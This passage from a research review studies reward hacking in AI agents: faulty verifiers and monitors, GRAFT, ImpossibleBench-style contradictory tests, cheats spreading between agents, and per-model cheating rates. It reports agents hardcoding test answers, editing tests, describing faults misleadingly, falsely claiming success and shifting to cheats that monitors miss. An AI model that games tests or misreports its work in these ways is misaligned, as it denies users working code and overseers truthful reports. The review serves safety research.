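Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography environments, using more sensitive monitors, a stronger judge, screening for probes and, in part, easier questions. In the medical environment, the improved probe setup cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe's accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%, but it caught 75% of hacks instead of 18% and wrongly flagged 48% of acceptable responses instead of 10%, so J rose from 0.08 to 0.27. Performance fell by only 1.2 points,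 perhaps because wrongly flagged responses were merely dropped.

The improved judge cut hacking in the biography environment by 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. All these results come from one small model that did not reason before answering, in environments where the researchers already knew the loophole.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A violation that the verifier systematically misses does not always spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about 105 extra tests per task instead. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and preregistered the analysis.

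The leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but models trained with them were only 0.20 points less accurate on 292 tasks kept out of training (90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse). About 15% of the programs that the leaky tests rewarded failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise for one of them.

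Some of that 15% was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed because of problems such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input.

The leak most likely stayed harmless because it offered no trick that worked across tasks. "Certainly" earned a reward on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests works only for that task. On the task with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on one that passed. The untrained models also produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that the tests were passing existing mistakes and the model was not learning new ones. When right and wrong programs both pass, they also get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. Every passing program failed the extra tests in only about 12% of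 groups with at least one pass.

The result is limited. Training on either set of tests raised accuracy on the held-out tasks by only 2 to 3 points, and the data barely rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a sizeable part of that gain. Larger models and longer runs might also find patterns that work across many tasks.

Developers can find such leaks with little compute. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The results predicted where undeserved rewards would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for just 18 tasks would remove about half of those rewards.

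### Occasional access to a trusted check

When a fully reliable check is too expensive to use on everything, a developer can use it some of the time. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* tested this by replacing the faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate checker on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, though slightly more slowly, and preventing this required an accurate check on every second step.

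The trusted check usually didn't remove the trigger. Instead, m still rose to 100%, and the models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then passed everything, so the models could learn only from the trusted steps. This explains the delay, since with one trusted step in ten, nine-tenths of the training steps are wasted once the trigger has spread.

Another experiment suggests that a developer could spread the trusted checks over individual responses. The planted error applied only some of the time, which has the same effect as sending a random share of the responses with the trigger to an accurate checker. When "python" worked 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy dropped at first but began to recover after about step 100. When it worked 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as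 with an accurate checker.

Expected reward helps to explain this. A response with made-up program output is almost never right, so at 50% it earns 0.5 on average. An honest response earns the model's accuracy on average, which starts near 0.2 but can reach 0.9. Cheating therefore earns more reward early on, but as the model keeps improving at arithmetic, honesty soon earns more at 50%, and does so much later at 80%.

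Retraining the verifier is an alternative when no trusted check is available. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed because the policy had found responses that a model judge wrongly passed. Retraining the judge on known errors like these prevented the collapses and cut the average number of wrongly passed responses from 655 to 42. A new search still found other responses that the retrained judges passed 8.75% to 31% of the time.

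### Learning the cheat and then deleting it

A penalty for detected cheating makes undetected cheating more attractive by comparison. If two ways of cheating both earn a reward of 1 and the monitor catches only one, a penalty of s reduces the reward for that one to 1 − s, and training moves the policy towards the one the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids creating this difference. Its method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters to update.

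1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Let the model work with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an episode, update both sets.
4. If it does, update only the set to discard, at double strength so that the overall pressure of training stays the same.
5. After training, delete the set to discard.

The developer also trains the model with only the keep set switched on, usually in a separate environment where cheating is impossible, so that the model works properly after the deletion.

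Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned both its solution and the program that checked it. The monitor detected only one of the several ways the model could cheat, but it detected that one every time. With a penalty, the detected kind of cheating disappeared, but the model cheated in an undetected way in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

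With GRAFT, the full model cheated in the way the monitor could detect in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training, and its task score was 79.2%, up from 60.2%. When the researchers updated both sets on every episode and then deleted one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts, so most of the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

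In this experiment, undetected cheating never took hold. Detected cheating already earned the full reward, so the model had nothing to gain by switching. This can't fully explain GRAFT's success, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller environments where the model used both kinds throughout. Ward and colleagues suggest that the discarded parameters absorb part of what the model learns from undetected cheating, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

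GRAFT should also make wrongful flags less harmful. When the monitor flags an honest episode by mistake, this doesn't discourage honest work, although the model loses whatever it learned from that episode when the parameters are deleted. The puzzle experiment did not test this because its monitor never flagged honest work.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors instead of language models. Models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. In a version of the puzzles where only half the prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method that adds an instruction to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards worked just as well.

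GRAFT can't help if the model never produces honest solutions, because training then has none to reinforce. This happened in one sorting task, where the model tried to cheat even on prompts where cheating earned nothing. A penalty did slightly better there, because it made honest sorting worth learning on more of the prompts.

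## Why rejecting correct work encourages cheating

An agent that can either work honestly or cheat compares the reward it gets from each. Penalties reduce the reward from cheating, but a verifier that rejects correct work also reduces the reward from honest work. This makes cheating relatively more attractive, even if it earns no more reward than before.

Suppose an honest agent solves half its tasks. An accepted solution gets a reward of 1, an honest failure gets 0 and a caught cheat gets −1. A cheat always passes unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d, so the average reward for cheating is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d. With an accurate checker, honest work averages 0.5, and cheating no longer has the higher average reward once d reaches 25%. If the checker rejects 40% of correct solutions, honest work averages only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the monitor has to catch 35% of cheats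 to remove the advantage of cheating.

For an agent that solves a share c of its tasks and loses s for a caught cheat, the detection rate at which cheating stops paying is

d = (1 − c(1 − w)) / (1 + s)

With s = 1, this gives:

| Share of tasks solved | w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% | 50% |

Wrongful rejection affects capable agents most, because they have the most reward from honest work to lose. If the checker rejects everything, honest work earns no reward regardless of skill, so an agent that could solve 90% of its tasks needs as much monitoring as one that could solve 20%.

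The compliance condition b ≤ Js also covers this case, which involves two verifiers, a monitor and an answer checker. J and s refer to the monitor, which may never flag honest work. When the answer checker rejects correct work, it raises b, the gain from cheating. In the running example, b rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Coding agents can usually run the tests before they submit, so they can try honestly first and consider cheating only if the tests fail. At that point, the expected reward is 0 for honesty and 1 − 2d for cheating, so the monitor has to catch half of all cheats to deter cheating, whatever w is. Wrongful rejection makes this situation more common. It arises on half the tasks with an accurate checker and on 70% of them with w = 0.4.

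### Tests that no correct solution can pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) copies tasks from two established coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests to contradict the specification. Every correct solution fails, so the wrongful rejection rate w is 100%. A solution that passes has almost certainly broken the specification, so researchers can measure cheating from the code without judging the agent's intentions.

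If the agent can only choose between a correct solution and a cheat that passes, m is also 100% and J = −1, so a larger penalty for failing the tests would only strengthen the incentive to cheat. Real test suites are rarely this bad, though some in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct solutions.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used the same idea to test theories from criminology on AI agents. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one test passed only if it rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. An agent counted as cheating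 if it edited the tests or if its final code passed the contradictory test.

Five models each attempted every task under six conditions, giving 120 registered episodes per model and 600 in total. Ozer and Nti later added two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, as an exploratory extension. The last three columns count only cheating episodes.

| Model | Cheated (of 120) | Recognised the conflict | Explained it clearly | Disclosed it at least partly |
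|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 78 | 23 | 46 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 82 | 30 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 91 | 19 | 63 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 (69%) | 83 | 70 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 (100%) | 120 | 0 | 17 |

The three registered models that cheated did so in 264 of the 600 episodes (44%). They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of these 264 episodes but explained it clearly in their reports in only 27%. Two language models made these judgements, and a finding counted only if both agreed. Counting partial disclosures, the agents told the user something about the conflict in 60% of cheating episodes, though often in language that hid the problem. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol described a test that required 100°C to equal 210°F as a "calibration expectation".

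The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes, so a capable agent could respond to it without cheating. A model's earlier answers about cheating were a poor predictor of whether it would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it beforehand.

Ozer and Nti also varied the instructions. They put pressure on some agents by mentioning repeated failures or a threatened shutdown, and told some that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high under pressure and 40% lower with the auditor notice, but neither effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.093 for both).

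These results don't rule out real effects in particular cases. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat had no effect. The auditor notice cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 97% to 75% but barely changed those of DeepSeek and Qwen. Both comparisons were exploratory. The repeated-failure result fits the mechanism best, because an agent whose work keeps being rejected has reason to expect little from another honest attempt.

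### Cheating or conflicting orders

The agents had two instructions they could not both follow, and Ozer and Nti had not told them which took priority. In ordinary software work, a written description may be out of date, and the tests may be a better guide to what the client wants. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that the tests were the source of truth because it wasn't allowed to change them. The instructions explicitly forbade editing the test file, and only 27 of the 264 cheating episodes involved doing so.

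But some of the tests were plainly wrong, and an agent that sincerely believed they were authoritative would have looked for a general rule behind them. In a binary search task, Gemini 3.6 Flash instead added a line that nobody who needed the function would want. It returned the expected value for the exact list and target in the test, while a correct algorithm handled every other input. In 94 of the 264 episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

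Whether an agent disclosed the conflict is a better test of wrongdoing than the code it wrote. A contractor given contradictory orders can reasonably follow either one, as long as the client is told about the contradiction. By this standard, Kimi K3 did little wrong in the 70 episodes where it explained the conflict clearly, and Gemini did badly throughout. Counting only the episodes in which the agent recognised the conflict and then either didn't mention it or described its code as following the specification reduces the total for the registered models from 264 to 61, or 10% of all episodes.

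A follow-up experiment supports the view that conflicting instructions caused most of the cheating. Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. Eighty of those episodes came from the two Claude models, which hadn't cheated before either. The other five models had cheated in 88% of the matching original episodes, so their 200 episodes are more informative.

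Besides setting a priority, the added wording told the agents to leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, and assured them that such a report was acceptable. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, but the assurance alone would change the incentives. If an honest report on an impossible task earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the detection rate needed to deter cheating drops from 50% to 25%.

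General instructions not to cheat have had weaker and less consistent effects. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an earlier model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 70% when asked not to reward hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, a prompt against hacking lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. Simply forbidding cheating may have less effect because it gives an agent no acceptable way to finish an impossible task. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ.

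Even a well-chosen instruction helps only with conflicts the operator has foreseen, so Ozer and Nti recommend checking how a model resolves unstated conflicts before deploying it.

### How a cheat spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also see what happened to other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, but the instructions were clearer than Ozer and Nti's. They forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required any agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

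One experiment tested the effect of rejected work almost in isolation. The agents could read the submissions of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, but had no cheat to copy. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of the 155 agents in teams of the same size with an empty record. This is the most direct evidence that seeing honest work fail encourages cheating, although all the agents worked on the same problem, so the size of the effect may differ on other problems.

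Telling agents how to get their code accepted had a larger effect. Of 68 lone agents told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. Ozer and Nti's instructions always included a similar statement, which may help explain their high rates of cheating.

In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The records appear to have been built up from the teams' own submissions, so teams with a cheat on record were probably working on problems that were easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate the difference. Another experiment avoided this bias by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record.

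| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat therefore added about 52 percentage points, a little over half the difference between 94% and 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

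Rejecting a cheat only weakly discouraged other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated themselves, compared with 7% of agents working alone in a different experiment.

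Vaid proposes that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat can withdraw the permission, but agents can still see the working code, which is the only code that passes the visible tests on these tasks. Agents working alone also cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no author or label (12 of 60, up from 4 of 60).

Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

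The agents lost the habit fairly easily. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, a cheat planted on the first problem spread from neighbour to neighbour, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The models' parameters did not change in these experiments, so the agents lost whatever they had picked up once it left their context.

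### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

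| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The other figures come from Gray Swan itself.

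How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 episodes and cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. On a benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), it cheated about 30% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 10%.

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In one environment designed to tempt agents to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark on agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative because they came from a few days' work, but they are a reason not to treat Gray Swan's lowest figures as rates for real use.

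There is less data from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to update and then said the tests were converted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

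### Scarce reward during training

No published experiment appears to have varied w during training while leaving a cheat available, so the effect of training a model on faulty tasks has to be inferred from related results.

The closest evidence comes from varying problem difficulty. Harder problems, like wrongful rejections, reduce the share of honest attempts that earn a reward. In a coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model can overwrite the function that runs its tests. They repeated the experiment with easier training problems, of which the untrained model solved 49%, compared with 20% of the standard set. Without a monitor, all the runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the models trained on that set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

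With ten runs per setting, a difference between ten and six could be chance, but the delay was clearly significant (p < 0.001). Hacking was also less common on easier problems when a monitor was in use. Wong and colleagues tested whether easier problems only postpone hacking by doubling the length of the runs on the easy set, but the results barely changed.

Expected reward alone doesn't explain the difference. A hack earned 3.5 points on either set, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.1 on the standard problems and 2.0 on the easy ones, so hacking paid more on both. The likelier explanation is the way GRPO scores a hack when the model first stumbles on one. If a share q of the responses in a group pass, each passing response has an advantage of

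√((1 − q) / q)

This value is 2.0 when 20% pass and about 1.0 when 49% pass. A hack that first appears among the standard problems therefore gets about twice the reinforcement, because fewer honest solutions pass alongside it. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all problems in a set are equally hard, but the result fits Wong and colleagues' suggestion that correct responses limit hacking.

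By the same formula, rejecting correct solutions should have the same effect as making the problems harder. If the tests rejected 40% of correct solutions to the easy set, only about 29% of honest attempts would pass, and the advantage of a hack would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. A task whose tests no correct solution can pass has no effect on training until the model finds a hack. A single hack in a group of 16 would then get an advantage of 3.9, and no honest attempt would be reinforced.

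Wrongly rejecting correct solutions could also make hacking earn more than honest work, even with an accurate monitor. With the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking earned 0.80 and an honest attempt earned 1.25. If the tests had also rejected 40% of correct solutions, an honest attempt would have earned only 0.83. Above a rejection rate of roughly 43%, hacking would have earned more.

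A model rewarded for hacks during training can also hack on impossible tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could exploit. Its hacking rate on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. Versions of the model first trained to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following the rules didn't reduce the hacking.

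In that experiment, the reward for hacking caused the effect without the tests having to reject any correct work. The experiment therefore supports only the later part of the argument, that reinforced hacks become a habit. The earlier part, that wrongful rejections make a model more likely to find and keep a hack, rests on the results for easier problems and the arithmetic of GRPO. If the earlier part is right, developers should take special care to repair or remove training tasks that only hacks can pass, because training on them can reinforce only hacks.

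## Choosing the size of the penalty, the rate of checking and the standard of evidence

Some verifier errors can't be fixed, but a designer can still choose how large the penalty is, how often to check and how much evidence a penalty requires. These choices interact, because a larger penalty can make up for rarer checks or for a verifier that flags less often.

### Rare checks with severe penalties

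Checking takes time and computing power, whereas raising a penalty takes almost none. Becker's model of crime therefore supports rare checks with severe penalties. As Kaplow restates the argument, an authority whose penalty is below the maximum can raise it and check less often, keeping the penalty multiplied by the probability of a check constant. Offenders expect the same loss, so deterrence doesn't change, and the authority saves money.

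The table applies this to the earlier example of a verifier with w = 0.1 and m = 0.2.

| Share of conduct checked | Penalty | Violator expects to lose | Honest agent expects to lose | Honest agents penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 8 | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

Errors alone do not refute Becker's argument. An honest agent's expected loss is 1 in every row, so a risk-neutral agent is equally willing to take part under all three schemes. Checking 1% of conduct penalises a hundredth as many honest agents as constant checking does, but each penalty is a hundred times as large. This is worse only if harm rises more than proportionally with the penalty, as it does for a risk-averse agent.

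Errors can weaken the argument for maximal penalties more when checks begin only after someone has noticed harm. Suppose halving the budget for investigations cuts the chance of identifying the right agent from 40% to 20%, but cuts the chance of blaming an innocent one only from 10% to 8%. Doubling the penalty then restores deterrence, but leaves the innocent agent's expected loss 60% higher than before the budget cut. Kaplow shows that maximal penalties need not be best in this case.

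Raising the penalty is also a poor substitute for checking more often in training with GRPO, which divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 responses where one is penalised, seven earn 1 and eight earn 0, a penalty of 10 gives the penalised response an advantage of −3.8. A penalty of 1,000 gives it −3.9, which can't make up for checking a hundredth as often. The larger penalty also shrinks the difference in advantage between a response that earned 1 and one that earned 0, from 0.39 to 0.004.

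### When audits flag honest applicants

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that scores applicants on several features, some of which applicants can fake. The firm announces how often it will audit each feature and what happens to applicants it catches. If p is the audit rate and Δ is the stakes, meaning how much worse off an applicant is when caught than when accepted, then faking carries an expected penalty of pΔ on top of its ordinary cost.

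In their example, a loan applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflating reported income at a cost of 0.3 or inflating reported assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses 2. With a 5% audit rate, inflating assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant does that. With a 40% rate, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Inflating assets costs less than inflating income, so it needs a higher audit rate. Rates of 20% on assets and 15% on income would be just enough, because each would raise the expected cost of faking to 0.6, the cost of the credential.

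A simpler version of the model adds wrongful flags. Unqualified applicants can be accepted only by faking. An audit always catches a fake, but it also flags an honest applicant with probability α. The table shows the share of correct decisions when 60% of applicants are qualified, α is 0.4 (deliberately high), acceptance is worth 1, faking lowers the payoff by 0.2 and the stakes are 4.

| Audit rate | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Correct decisions |
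|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fake | apply | 60.0% |
| 10% | fake | apply | 61.6% |
| 20% | stay away | apply | 95.2% |
| 40% | stay away | apply | 90.4% |
| 60% | stay away | apply | 85.6% |
| 70% | stay away | stay away | 40.0% |

Faking stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of (1 − 0.2) / 4 = 20%, and accuracy jumps. Further audits only flag honest applicants, because no fakers remain. Above 62.5%, the risk of a wrongful flag outweighs the value of acceptance, so qualified applicants withdraw too. If more than 71% of applicants in this example were qualified, accuracy wouldn't rise at first, because the first audits would flag more honest applicants than fakers.

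Wrongful flags weaken deterrence in the compliance condition b ≤ Js, but not here, because an unqualified applicant who doesn't fake doesn't apply and so is never audited.

Many combinations of audit rate and stakes deter faking equally well, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm and society would choose different ones. In the example, any combination with pΔ = 0.8 stops the faking. Suppose that auditing everyone would cost 0.24 per applicant, that a wrongful flag does harm equal to half the square of the stakes, and that the law caps the stakes at 8.

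| | Stakes | Audit rate | Applicants wrongly flagged | Firm's loss | Harm to those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that ignores the harm | 8 | 10% | 2.4% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Planner that counts it | 2 | 40% | 9.6% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The firm's losses are the cost of audits and the qualified applicants it turns away. Both shrink as audits become rarer, so the firm chooses the harshest penalty the law allows. The planner flags four times as many honest people as the firm but does a quarter of the harm. If faking becomes more tempting, the planner should audit more and leave the penalty as it is.

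This disagreement depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than the stakes. If harm grew in proportion to the stakes, every combination would do the same total harm, and the planner would also choose rare, severe penalties. Whether the assumption holds for AI agents depends on the penalty. Blocking one command may delay the user by a minute, while ending a long session may make them lose a day's work.

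The model also assumes that the firm commits to its announced policy and that applicants respond optimally to it in a single encounter. Language models may not respond optimally, since those that Zhang and colleagues tested made limited use of a description of their audit rule. The model further assumes that detection depends on which features applicants fake and not on how much, that faking never makes anyone better qualified, and that there are no appeals. The results come from proofs and simulations, not from data on real applicants.

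Suppose an agent can fake either of two features, and stopping it requires a 50% audit rate on each. An audit budget that covers only one of them achieves nothing, because the agent switches to the other. A coding agent that can either edit the tests or write code for specific test inputs presents the same problem. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which of many features to cover with a fixed budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

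### How much evidence to require

Suppose a monitor gives each response a suspicion score and flags any score above a threshold. Scores for acceptable responses are normally distributed around 0 and scores for violations around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the number of errors among 950 acceptable responses and 50 violations. Its last two columns give the penalty needed under the compliance condition to deter a violation that gains the agent 7, and an honest agent's expected loss under that penalty.

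| Threshold | w | m | J | Errors per 1,000 | Penalty needed | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.62 | 296 | 11.2 | 3.46 |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 | 159 | 10.3 | 1.63 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 79 | 11.2 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.48 | 47 | 14.7 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 0.30 | 40 | 23.2 | 0.14 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 0.16 | 43 | 44.5 | 0.06 |

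A threshold of 1.0 maximises J, while a threshold of about 2.5 minimises total errors. At 2.5 the monitor misses more than two-thirds of violations, and the error count is low only because violations are rare. With a penalty of 10, this threshold deters violations that gain the agent up to 3.0, compared with 6.8 at a threshold of 1.0. The error count also assumes 50 violations, which will be too few if agents respond to the weaker deterrent by violating more often.

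The way to minimise total errors is to penalise whenever guilt is more than 50% likely, which is the civil-law test of "more likely than not". Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, points out that this test minimises errors only if behaviour is taken as given; otherwise, the surest way to avoid errors in court is to hold no trials.

Kaplow's answer starts from how changing the threshold affects behaviour. Some people have an opportunity to do something harmful, others have an opportunity to do something acceptable that looks similar, and anyone can choose to do neither. With a penalty of 10, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 raises a violator's expected loss from 6.9 to 8.4 and an honest agent's from 0.67 to 1.59. This deters violations worth between 6.9 and 8.4 to the agent, but it also discourages acceptable activities worth between 0.67 and 1.59.

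Suppose there are 30 such violations, each doing harm of 12, and 200 such activities. Kaplow counts the offender's gain as part of social welfare, so preventing a violation is worth about 12 − 7.7 = 4.3, or 130 for all 30. The higher threshold is better because the activities that the lower one would chill are worth more, about 225. If each violation did harm of 20, preventing all 30 would be worth about 370, and the lower threshold would be better. A developer would probably not count an agent's reward from cheating as a benefit. Preventing the 30 violations would then be worth 360 even if each did harm of only 12, so the lower threshold would again be better.

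This calculation doesn't include the probability that a flagged agent is guilty. Suppose 1,000 agents that will cheat whatever the penalty are added. A flagged agent is now more likely to be guilty, so weaker evidence would meet the "more likely than not" test. But accepting weaker evidence would deter none of the new agents and would chill as many honest agents as it would have without them, so the best threshold for deterrence stays the same.

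How likely an action is to be harmful matters when a verifier decides whether to allow it before it happens. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm and a 90% chance of providing 2 units of benefit. Blocking it prevents 5 units of expected harm and gives up 1.8 units of expected benefit, so the verifier should block it even though it is probably harmless. A developer who uses the same score to block commands and to penalise agents may therefore need a different threshold for each.

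According to Kaplow's 2012 paper, maximising J is right only when there is no acceptable activity to chill, everyone faces the check whether or not they violate, and deterrence is too weak. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof may well maximise incentives in this way, though it doesn't minimise expected error, and that the higher standard in civil-law countries gives up some incentive to reduce errors. Kaplow objects that a test based on the likelihood of guilt must take into account how common violations are, and maximising J does not. In the table, the two methods agree only if half of all responses are violations.

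The number of wrongful penalties is also a misleading guide to the threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of 1.0, only 100 of 1,000 honest agents think an activity is worth the risk, and the monitor penalises 16 of them. At 1.5, 900 take part and it penalises 60. Wrongful penalties nearly quadruple, although each participating agent's risk of one falls from 16% to about 7%. Kaplow proves that the number of wrongful penalties rises whenever a higher threshold brings in enough honest people.

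### Combining the three choices

Raising the threshold and the penalty together can protect honest agents without weakening deterrence. In the last two columns of the table, moving the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the required penalty from 10.3 to 14.7 but cuts the honest agent's expected loss from 1.63 to 0.33. Kaplow presents this as a new version of Becker's argument, in which severity makes it possible to discourage acceptable conduct less, instead of to spend less on checking. On this reasoning, the possibility of mistakes strengthens the case for high penalties.

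This is harder than the table suggests, because the table assumes a normal distribution, in which acceptable responses almost never get very high scores. Real monitors make systematic errors, some with high confidence. If 1% of acceptable responses trigger an error that gives them an extreme score, the honest agent's expected loss is about 0.39 at a threshold of 2.5 and rises to 0.54 at 3.0. Raising the threshold no longer screens out the remaining errors, and the larger penalty that comes with it makes each one worse.

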